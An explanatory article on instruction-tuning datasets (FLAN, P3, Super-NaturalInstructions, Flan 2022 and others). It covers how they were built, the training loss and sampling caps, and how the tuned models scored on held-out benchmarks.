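# Instruction-tuning datasets from FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions to synthetic chat data

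## What is an instruction-tuning dataset, and what does training on one do?

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests paired with good answers. Developers train a language model on these pairs so that it does what a user asks instead of only continuing text. The open collections range from a thousand hand-picked pairs to more than ten million. Some consist of old academic test items reworded as requests, some of conversations with chatbots, and some of text that another language model generated. All of them raise the question of how much of a tuned model's behaviour comes from these pairs and how much was present before tuning.

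### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained on requests. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text to train the model to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after a given passage. To generate text, software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. A base model continues a request in the same way as any other passage.

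The results can miss the point of a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes this problem in its base model GPT-3 partly to this objective, which is to predict the next word of internet text and not to perform the user's task. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produces similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could well come from a list of exercises. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports the same behaviour in LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, LaMDA-PT continued with a dog running after a cat.

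Neither failure proves that the model lacks the skill. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, LaMDA-PT scored 51.0% with no examples in the prompt, where guessing gives 50%. With five solved examples, it scored 92.3%. Wei and colleagues then tuned the same model on kinds of task other than sentiment analysis, and the tuned model (FLAN) scored 92.6% with no examples. Tuning raised the score about as much as five examples did, which suggests that the skill came from pretraining. On the first round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether a passage supports a statement, tuning helped but five examples did not. The base model scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five, while FLAN scored 47.7%.

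### The training loss

Instruction tuning is supervised training of a base model on pairs of a prompt (the request, with any text it refers to) and a completion (the desired answer). The model still predicts one token at a time, as in pretraining. The data differ, and so do the tokens that count. For a prompt $x$ and a completion of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

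where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to bring the total down.

The loss sum includes only completion tokens. The software passes prompt and completion through the model as one sequence and multiplies each prompt token's term by zero, which practitioners call masking. The prompt still shapes every prediction because it remains in the model's context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking: the model should learn to write the reply and not the user's question, and a loss on prompts wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise them. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) measured a sample of Flan 2022,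 Google's large task collection, and found that the average prompt was more than eleven times as long as the average completion. Without masking, roughly nine-tenths of the loss terms in that sample would train the model to predict the prompt.

Masking the prompt is a convention, though, and several groups have tested it. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including prompt tokens in the loss as well, except for fixed template text. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gave prompt tokens a fractional weight. On data with short completions, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. In the largest comparison, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, covering five base models, three datasets and 35 combinations of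 prompt and completion weights. The standard masked loss never had the best average score, and the best combination beat it by 6.55% on average.

That figure somewhat overstates the alternative's advantage, because it compares the best of 35 combinations, chosen by the same benchmark scores, with one fixed setting. The gain was under 5% in nine of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that in many cases, though not all, training a base model on the prompts alone, with no answers, improved its instruction following. A model cannot learn how to answer from data without answers, so in those cases the base model must already have had most of the ability.

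### The chat format

Most current datasets come as conversations. Wang and colleagues converted twelve differently structured datasets to one such format. One marker token opens each user message, another opens each reply, and an end-of-text marker closes the reply. A conversation of several rounds becomes one long sequence, in which the model learns to predict each reply from everything before it. The loss covers the end marker as well as the reply's words, so the model also learns when to stop. Generation halts when the trained model produces that marker, whereas a base model might go on to write another exercise.

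### One film review in three formats

The same source material can become very different training data. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which several task collections draw on, holds 50,000 film reviews labeled as positive or negative, half for training and half for testing. All of them express strong opinions. One short review, labeled "negative", comes from a parent whose children chose an animated Oz film. The parent enjoys hearing Liza Minnelli as Dorothy but complains of "too many bad songs" and crude animation.

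The table shows this review in three forms. The templated item is worded like real Flan 2021 items in *FLAN 500*, a dataset that a user uploaded to Hugging Face. The item with a task definition is in another Hugging Face upload, *task284 imdb classification*. That upload copies one task from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection whose contributors wrote a definition for every task. The chat turn is invented.

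| Format | Prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Templated item | "Determine the sentiment:", the review, then the options "negative" and "positive" | negative |
| Super-NaturalInstructions item | A definition of the task, two reviews with correct labels, two with deliberately wrong labels, then the review | negative |
| Chat turn | "Would my five-year-old like this?", then the review | Probably not much. This parent liked Liza Minnelli as Dorothy but found the songs weak and the animation crude for its time. A five-year-old may not mind the drawing, so the songs are the bigger worry. The 1939 film is a safer choice. |

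In the templated item, the whole loss falls on one word and the end marker. It rewards judging the review's overall sentiment and replying with a listed option, so a helpful paragraph of explanation would count as an error. The base model could already classify review sentences when given a few examples, so much of what it learns from such an item is probably the form of the answer. The loss also pushes the model towards the label whether or not the label is right. One review in the Flan sample calls its film a "guaranteed laugh" and urges readers to see it, but is labelled "negative". The reviewer may have been joking.

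The Super-NaturalInstructions item also trains the model to produce the same single word, but its prompt runs to at least 3,000 characters and states the rule in full. The model can therefore lower its loss by using the definition, the solved examples or both. Training on many tasks with different definitions ought to encourage the model to use the instructions, though on this task alone it could ignore the definition and still do well.

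The loss on the chat turn has dozens of terms, and only the first few cover the verdict. The rest train the model to match the response's tone, length and order of points, and to stay close to what the reviewer wrote. A model could get the verdict wrong and still score well on most of the tokens. The closing sentence also trains the model to volunteer a fact that isn't in the prompt.

Real collections differ as sharply as these three items. Wang and colleagues found that completions in ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations that users shared online, are on average more than eleven times as long as those in Flan 2022. The Super-NaturalInstructions paper lists the skew towards short outputs among the dataset's limitations. The skew shows when people use the trained models. OpenAI reported that, on requests from paying customers, its labellers preferred answers from its InstructGPT models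 to those from a model trained on FLAN. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on human rankings of model outputs.

### How researchers test a tuned model

Zero-shot evaluation gives the model an instruction and a new input, with no solved examples. Few-shot evaluation adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Held-out evaluation uses tasks that researchers excluded from the tuning data, so that a good score shows generalisation rather than training on those tasks.

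Studies differ in how strictly they define "held-out". Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and removed the whole cluster before testing on any part of it, so they had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, set aside 154 tasks from 12 categories and also dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Neither rule covers pretraining, so a test item absent from the tuning data could still have been on a web page that the base model trained on. Wei and colleagues checked for this and found plenty of overlapping text, but no general sign that it had raised FLAN's scores.

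Seven measures recur in this literature. ROUGE-L, the main score for Super-NaturalInstructions, compares an output with a reference answer by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words,

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

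If the reference is "the film is bad" and the output is "the film is good", the LCS is three words and the score is 0.75, even though the verdicts are opposite. The measure is more reliable over many outputs. When Wang and colleagues compared several systems, ROUGE-L scores correlated almost perfectly with human judgments (0.998), though they warn that on rewriting tasks a model can score highly by copying its input.

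The other six are benchmarks:

- MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- GSM8K sets grade-school mathematics word problems and checks the final answer.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collects 23 reasoning-heavy tasks on which PaLM, a large Google model of 2022, did worse than human raters.
- TyDiQA tests question answering in 11 languages from very different families, usually with the relevant passage supplied.
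- HumanEval gives a description of a short program and runs the model's code to see whether it works.
- AlpacaEval sends 805 open-ended requests and reports how often a judge model, originally GPT-4, prefers the answers to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

### The main datasets, 2021 to 2023

The table below separates who wrote the prompts from who wrote the completions, because the two often differ. The sizes of the task collections are estimates from *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), because each collection counts its tasks and examples differently. Most of the other sizes are the counts that Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained on, after some splitting and filtering.

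| Dataset | Date | Source of prompts | Source of completions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | Apr 2021 | Researchers' instructions to crowdworkers | Existing datasets | 620,000 |
| Flan 2021 | Sep 2021 | Templates over 62 datasets | Existing datasets | 4.4 million |
| P3 | Oct 2021 | Templates over existing datasets | Existing datasets | 12 million |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Apr 2022 | Task definitions by 88 contributors | Mostly existing datasets | 5 million |
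| Flan 2022 | Oct 2022 | Earlier collections and new templates | Existing datasets, some with written reasoning | 15 million |
| Self-Instruct | Dec 2022 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 82,000 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Dec 2022 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 68,000 |
| Alpaca | Mar 2023 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 |
| ShareGPT (Vicuna's data) | Mar 2023 | Chatbot users | Various chatbots | 169,000 |
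| GPT4-Alpaca | Apr 2023 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 52,000 |
| Dolly | Apr 2023 | Company employees | Company employees | 15,000 |
| Open Assistant 1 | Apr 2023 | Volunteers | Volunteers | 35,000 |
| LIMA | May 2023 | Web forums and the researchers | Web forums, wikiHow and the researchers | 1,000 |
| Tülu 2 | Nov 2023 | Mixture of earlier datasets | People and models | 326,000 |

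## How were existing language datasets turned into instructions?

The four earliest collections in the table above mostly reuse answers from existing datasets. Researchers had already paid people to label film reviews, translate sentences and write questions about passages. The collections add wording that turns each example into a request.

In textual entailment, for example, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. (It is also called natural language inference, or NLI.) Each record in an entailment dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. In an invented record, the premise is "The band cancelled its Berlin show", the hypothesis is "The band played in Berlin", and the label is 2, which means contradiction. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) gives a template for such records: "If {Premise}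 is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The possible answers are listed as yes, maybe, no. Software copies the two sentences into the slots and uses the label to look up the answer. The list counts from 0, so label 2 becomes "no". This template could turn all 570,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, a well-known entailment dataset, into training examples.

The collections differ mainly in who wrote the wording, and in whether they wrote it before or after the data existed.

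### Natural Instructions: guidelines for crowdworkers

Some datasets already had detailed instructions. When researchers hire crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, they write guidelines that explain the job, warn about common mistakes and show good and bad answers. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) reused such guidelines as instructions for language models. They obtained the guidelines and the workers' raw answers from the builders of nine datasets, most of them for question answering.

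Guidelines of this kind usually cover a series of steps, with 7 for the QASC dataset and 19 for MCTACO. The team split each series into its smallest self-contained tasks. QASC supplied six: writing a topic word, writing a fact, combining facts, writing a question, answering it, and writing a wrong answer. The collection therefore includes many intermediate tasks that ordinary benchmarks leave out. Of its 61 tasks, 13 involve writing a question and 8 involve writing an incorrect answer.

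The team then copied each guideline by hand into a fixed set of fields, including a title, a one-sentence prompt, a full definition, things to avoid, points of emphasis, and positive and negative examples with reasons. They fixed typos, cut repetition and wrote missing examples and explanations, so the instructions are edited versions of what the workers saw. Each task took 5 to 34 hours. To check the finished instructions, the team asked other people to use them to answer 240 examples from 12 tasks, and more than 96% of the answers were correct.

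Mishra and colleagues count 193,000 examples, with at most 6,500 per task. The 620,000 figure in the table above probably refers to a version without that limit. The method depends on dataset builders who kept their guidelines and were willing to share them, which helps explain why it began with only nine datasets.

### Flan 2021: ten templates for each dataset

Wei and colleagues started from finished datasets and wrote the wording afterwards. They took 62 from a public library, TensorFlow Datasets, and sorted them into twelve clusters:

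- entailment
- reading comprehension
- commonsense reasoning
- reading comprehension that needs common sense
- questions answered from memory ("closed-book")
- sentiment
- paraphrase detection
- coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to)
- turning structured data into text
- translation
- summarisation
- a miscellaneous group

FLAN uses ten handwritten templates for each dataset. Datasets for the same type of task have separate templates, because a question about a film review does not suit a restaurant review. Up to three of the ten reverse the task. For example, a sentiment dataset also has templates that ask for a film review, so a dataset with one-word labels can supply some long completions too. Each training example uses one of its dataset's ten templates, chosen at random.

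FLAN worded its prompts differently from earlier work. Wei and colleagues compare three prompts for the same entailment example. The T5 prompt, written for an older Google model, is little more than a tag with the dataset's name. The GPT-3 prompt resembles a passage that the model might continue, and ends with "true, false, or neither? answer:". The FLAN prompt asks directly whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Base models handle this last style badly. LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model, scored near zero with FLAN's prompts on most tasks that require free text, so the team tested it with GPT-3's prompts instead.

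#### The OPTIONS suffix

A model that can write anything may not answer a classification question with one of the permitted answers. The usual solution was rank classification, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers and records the most probable one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "definitely" 0.15, "it does" 0.10 and "no" 0.35. More than half of the probability is on affirmative answers, but rank classification records "no" because it compares only "yes" with "no".

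Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by ending each classification prompt with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. The list helps the model concentrate its probability on those wordings. It also means that FLAN seldom has to infer the permitted answers to a classification task from the instruction alone.

#### Holding out whole clusters

Before testing on a cluster, Wei and colleagues removed all of it from training, along with overlapping clusters where necessary. Two sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other, so they dropped the paraphrase datasets when testing entailment and the entailment datasets when testing paraphrase. When testing reading comprehension with common sense, they dropped both the reading comprehension and common sense clusters. They concede that the sorting into clusters is partly subjective.

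### How often does each dataset appear?

Existing datasets vary widely in size. CB, a small entailment dataset, has 250 training examples, while one part of ANLI has more than 100,000. If training examples were drawn purely at random, most would come from the largest datasets.

Flan 2021 limits them in two ways. It uses at most 30,000 training examples from any dataset, and it applies a cap when deciding how often to sample from each one. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples and the cap is $K$, the probability that the next training example comes from that dataset is

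$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

Wei and colleagues set $K$ to 3,000. With three datasets of 30,000, 2,000 and 400 examples, the capped sizes add up to 5,400, which gives the following shares.

| Examples in dataset | Counted as | Share with the cap | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 56% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 37% | 6% |
| 400 | 400 | 7% | 1% |

With the cap, the software can still draw any of the 30,000 examples, but each is a tenth as likely to come up as an example from the two smaller datasets. The cap is a compromise between sampling datasets in proportion to their size and giving them equal shares. With equal shares, each of the 400 examples would come up 75 times as often as each of the 30,000, and the model might memorise the small dataset.

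Other collections used different limits. Super-NaturalInstructions kept at most 6,500 examples per task. Webson and colleagues combined and shuffled all their training datasets, capping each at 500,000 examples divided by its number of templates.

FLAN's instruction tuning was small compared with its pretraining. It ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens including prompts. The base model had already trained on 2.49 trillion, roughly ten thousand times as many. A run this short could hardly have taught the model French or world knowledge from scratch, but it could change how the model uses them. T0, which Webson and colleagues trained, had far more tuning: their estimates of computing time and carbon emissions imply around 25 billion tokens for a single run, or about 2% of T0's pretraining.

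### P3: prompts from volunteers

P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, came from BigScience, a year-long research project that aimed to study large models openly, outside the big technology companies. Its organisers put out a public call for prompts, and Webson and colleagues report that 36 contributors from 24 institutions in 8 countries wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Anyone with accepted prompts for at least three datasets became a co-author. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool these volunteers used and gives different totals for January 2022: 2,052 prompts for 170 datasets, from almost 50 people.

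PromptSource runs in a web browser. A contributor chooses a dataset, reads some of its examples, types a template and immediately sees its output on real data. The templates are written in Jinja, a language often used to generate web pages. Names in double curly brackets mark the slots, and three vertical bars separate the prompt from the completion. The team first tried ordinary program code, which could express anything but was hard for others to analyse and reuse. They also considered a fixed set of rules, but could not list enough to cover all the tasks. Jinja allows simple logic, so a template can skip examples that it doesn't fit or choose among several correct answers.

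The contributor then records whether the template expresses the dataset's original task, which answers are valid, whether the prompt lists them, and how to score the results. The template is added to the pool after automatic tests and a review by another contributor.

Prompt quality was hard to judge. When several people label the same example, a project can measure how often they agree, but two good prompts for one dataset may have nothing in common. The organisers therefore relied on written guidelines. A prompt had to state its task in natural language that a non-specialist adult could understand. Templates could not ask for the answer's numerical position in the text, so the model copies the answer's words instead. The completion had to contain only the answer, with any opening such as "The answer is" placed in the prompt. This last rule avoids arbitrary variation, but it also prevents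 the model from learning from these examples how people usually phrase a reply.

Within these limits, the organisers wanted variety, so they asked for five to ten prompts per dataset and encouraged unusual ones. In one prompt for a dataset of duplicate questions, the writer poses as a Quora administrator and asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. Some prompts reverse the task, as in Flan 2021. Only some prompts list the permitted answers, although early experiments suggested that those without a list did worse.

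Webson and colleagues trained T0 on part of P3. They started with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that had been trained first to fill in missing pieces of text, then on another 100 billion tokens to continue text. They held out four kinds of task: entailment, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word applies). They used one model for all four, whereas FLAN needed a separate model for each cluster. They also trained T0 on none of the datasets OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3.

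### Super-NaturalInstructions: a definition for every task

Super-NaturalInstructions returned to detailed instructions and gathered them on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues simplified the earlier format to three parts. The definition fully explains how to turn the input into the output, and includes the warnings and points of emphasis, which the earlier format listed separately. Positive examples show correct outputs and negative examples show wrong ones, each with a short explanation. An average task has a definition of 57 words, 2.8 positive examples, 2.4 negative ones and about 3,100 examples to solve.

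The 88 contributors were either language-processing practitioners who answered a public invitation or students in a course at Arizona State University. They drew on public datasets, the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, and simple artificial tasks such as comparing numbers or finding the longest palindrome in a string. The organisers encouraged them to reuse a dataset's original guidelines where available.

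Automatic tests checked every submission for missing fields, duplicate examples and badly unbalanced labels. One or two experienced contributors then reviewed the instructions, usually in four to six rounds over several days. English tasks had a third stage, in which three crowdworkers commented on the wording and one of the paper's authors revised it. The organisers skipped this stage for other languages because good crowdworkers were hard to find.

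Super-NaturalInstructions has 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. These counts are not directly comparable with those of the other collections, because one source dataset can supply many tasks. Wang and colleagues also measured the length of the instructions in all four collections, which gives a clearer contrast.

| Collection | Source of the wording | Average instruction | Includes wrong answers as examples | Model trained on it |
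|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | Crowdworkers' guidelines, edited | 134 words | Yes | BART, 140 million parameters |
| Flan 2021 | Google researchers, after the fact | 8 words | No | FLAN, 137 billion |
| P3 | Volunteers, after the fact | 25 words | No | T0, 11 billion |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 88 contributors, partly from guidelines | 57 words | Yes | Tk-Instruct, 11 billion |

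### How well did the tuned models do?

All four teams compared their models with larger ones from OpenAI and reported wins, some more convincing than others.

The BART result is the weakest. Mishra and colleagues tuned this small model on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. It scored 32 ROUGE-L with full instructions and 13 when they trained and tested it without any. The second figure is easy to beat, because a model given only the input of an unfamiliar task has to guess what to do with it. GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger, scored 24 with the full instructions. But when the team removed the negative examples from the prompts, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's only to 35. GPT-3 also scored higher, 33 to 17, on a stricter test in which BART had not trained on any question-writing tasks. BART's lead therefore came largely from training on an unusual prompt format that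 GPT-3 handled poorly.

#### FLAN against GPT-3 and its own base model

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Wei and colleagues took GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper, and for FLAN they used the template that did best on a separate set of development examples. The choice of template can matter a great deal. On CB, FLAN averaged 64.1% across its templates but reached 83.9% with the selected one, though the test has only 56 examples, so a single answer is worth almost two points. OpenAI had likewise adjusted GPT-3's prompts on development data where it could.

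The comparison with FLAN's own base model is more useful for seeing what tuning adds. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, for two translation tests. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |

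For translation into French, tuning helped about as much as putting five examples in the prompt, as it had on the sentiment test in the previous section. For translation into Romanian, it helped less. The base model could evidently translate into both languages before tuning, but FLAN showed only part of that ability in Romanian.

Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that consist of finishing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which take the form of sentence completion. Its score rose from 79.5% to 92.2% on StoryCloze, which tests whether a model can pick the right ending to a story, but fell from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande, a coreference test. On ReCoRD, a completion task outside these seven, FLAN scored 67.8%, compared with 87.6% for the base model given one example. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely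 redundant when the task matches what the model did in pretraining. This accounts for the lack of a gain, but not for a loss as large as the one on ReCoRD.

#### T0 against GPT-3

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The comparison was stricter on T0, because Webson and colleagues reported its median score over all the prompts for a dataset but used the single published score for GPT-3. They also tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, an entailment test. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with OpenAI's published prompt, below the 63.5% in OpenAI's paper, and its median score with the other nine was 53%, close to guessing. T0's untuned base model did not outperform GPT-3 on entailment, so T0's advantage there came from tuning.

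The two exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. When the team removed the instructions describing the task from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. The same change made no substantial difference on Winogrande.

#### Tk-Instruct against InstructGPT

Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, also based on T5, on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. All systems in the table below except the first were given each task's definition and two solved examples, so their results are few-shot.

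| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | none | 28.5 |
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

The last row is an estimated upper bound, the score of a model trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples of each test task. Tk-Instruct closed about 72% of the gap between untuned T5 and that bound without training on any of the test tasks. In a separate check on 60 tasks, crowdworkers rated its answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time.

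There is more reason for caution about its lead over InstructGPT. Tk-Instruct was trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly this layout, while OpenAI had trained InstructGPT for customers' requests. To save money, the team also scored the two OpenAI models on only 20 examples per task, compared with up to 100 for the other models. However, InstructGPT may have had an advantage too, because its training data, which OpenAI had not released, may have overlapped with the test tasks.

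T0's score shows how much prompt layout can matter. T0 had matched GPT-3 on most of its own tests, but here it barely beat its untuned base model or a baseline that copied an example's answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too different in style from P3's. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) introduced xP3, which adds 30 multilingual datasets to P3 and covers 46 languages, with the prompts still in English. This time the prompts were in P3's style, and a model tuned on xP3 did much better than the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct, which has the same size and base model. Sutawika and colleagues also attribute the gap to prompt style. The datasets differ in other ways too, but together the two results suggest that these models partly learned the prompt style of their own collection.

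### Limits that the builders acknowledged

Three of the four collections lean heavily towards English. P3 excluded other languages by design. The Flan 2021 templates are in English, and its datasets include other languages mainly for translation. Natural Instructions has no tasks in other languages. Super-NaturalInstructions has 576 non-English tasks, but Wang and colleagues still call it biased towards English. Their non-English test can be partly solved by copying the answer from a solved example, which scored 50.3, close to InstructGPT's 52.8. The multilingual Tk-Instruct scored 66.1.

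Short answers are the other common weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest that their collection's skew towards short answers may reflect which tasks already had datasets. The training set-ups reinforced the skew, since FLAN and T0 both cut prompts off at 1,024 tokens and completions at 256. Inputs in most summarisation datasets average more than 1,024 tokens, so Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on summarisation but did not test it on that task.

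The FLAN paper acknowledges that its instructions are short, typically a single sentence, and that the model fails some simple requests. It gave the wrong word when asked for the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. Webson and colleagues note that T0's zero-shot scores remain well below those of models trained directly on each task. They also found that T0++, a version trained on more datasets, replied "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism.

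## Did training on more tasks teach models to follow instructions?

The builders of the first task collections hoped that training on enough different tasks would teach models the general skill of reading a new task's description and carrying it out. Higher scores on held-out tasks are consistent with that hope, but also with models learning only what answers in such datasets usually look like and otherwise relying on abilities the base model already had. Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who built T0, wrote that they "remain agnostic as to why prompts support generalization". Later experiments changed one part of the data at a time, and their results do not all support the same explanation.

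### More tasks, more datasets, more templates

Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters (entailment, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning) and tuned on up to seven others, adding them one at a time, beginning with those that had the most datasets. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Each addition brought both more datasets and a new type of task, so either could explain the gain. Because the clusters were added in only one order, we also can't tell which ones helped most.

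For T0, Sanh and colleagues varied templates and datasets separately. With the datasets fixed, training on one template per dataset substantially improved performance on held-out tasks over the untuned model. Using an average of 5.7 templates per dataset raised the median score further on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across differently worded test prompts on 7. Adding the templates that reverse or otherwise change a dataset's original task raised the median again on 9 datasets and narrowed the spread on 8.

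Going from 39 training datasets to 49, and then to 55, raised the median score both times on all five datasets that stayed held out. But the spread across prompts narrowed on only one of the five at the first step and two at the second. Varied tasks seem to make a model better at new tasks, while varied wording seems to make it less sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. However, the added datasets came from the tests OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and from SuperGLUE, a benchmark suite, so they may have resembled the held-out tests more than an average dataset would.

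Wang and colleagues, who had far more tasks, trained a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on random subsets of their 757 English training tasks. The score on held-out tasks grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks, from 48.4 ROUGE-L with 128 tasks to 54.3 with all 757, or roughly 2.3 points per doubling. Training on more tasks could also make up for using a smaller model. T5-large, with about a quarter of the parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, nearly matching the larger model trained on 128.

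Adding more examples of each task helped much less than adding more tasks. The score levelled off at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 in total, out of the millions in the collection. Sixty-four examples are few for learning a task from scratch, so this also suggests that the base model already had much of the ability.

### The disagreement over small models

Wei and colleagues repeated FLAN's cluster experiment on models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks in the two largest models but worsened it in the other three. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model would have room left to learn how instructions work in general.

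T0's results weaken that explanation, because its 3-billion-parameter version improved with tuning. Sanh and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the difference. T0's base model, T5, was first trained to fill in missing text, which often works better than only predicting the next word, and P3's templates are longer and more varied than FLAN's. The difference in templates might also explain why adding more of them helped T0 but made a negligible difference to FLAN.

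Neither team tested these explanations directly, but a later result favours the first. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on Flan 2021. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. Flan 2021 could apparently help a small model, provided it had T5's design and pretraining.

### Flan 2022

Flan 2022 combines most of the earlier collections. It includes Flan 2021, the parts of P3 that Flan 2021 lacked, and Super-NaturalInstructions, and adds dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data. Longpre and colleagues report mixture weights of 46% for Flan 2021 together with the new dialogue and programming tasks, 28% for P3 and 25% for Super-NaturalInstructions.

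#### Scaling to 1,836 tasks

The team trained T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of 8 to 800 tasks, and on the full collection of 1,836. Every subset included eight "held-in" tasks, and the team tested the models on new examples from these tasks. Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Scores on MMLU, which they kept out of training, rose log-linearly with the number of tasks. Only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before the full collection.

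One would expect this contrast if extra tasks teach the model something general. They take training time and capacity from the eight held-in tasks, yet they improve results on exams the model has never practised. The model could still have learned something shallow, such as how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The number of tasks is also a poor measure of variety. Longpre and colleagues estimate that Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 1,556 of the tasks in Flan 2022. When they weighted all sources equally and left out one at a time, removing Super-NaturalInstructions lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing Flan 2021 lowered it to 45.7, and removing the P3 data lowered it to 44.7, though each of those collections has only 62 tasks by the same count. Longpre and colleagues caution that a model may saturate on too many tasks from one source.

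A comparison with OPT-IML, a similar collection from Meta, supports the same conclusion. About 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022. Yet the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4% on few-shot MMLU, compared with 47.1% for OPT-IML's 175-billion-parameter model. The base models differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the data. But the choice of tasks can hardly explain it, and the researchers suspect that the templates and the mix of prompt formats matter more.

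#### Few-shot templates, inversion and balancing

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of each ingredient by removing one at a time and retraining the 3-billion-parameter T5. They also trained the same model on each of the older collections. Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

| Training data | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022, complete | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
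| Without few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| Without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| Flan 2021 alone | 68.4 / 56.3 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
| P3 alone | 70.5 / 62.8 | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions alone | 50.3 / 42.2 | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |

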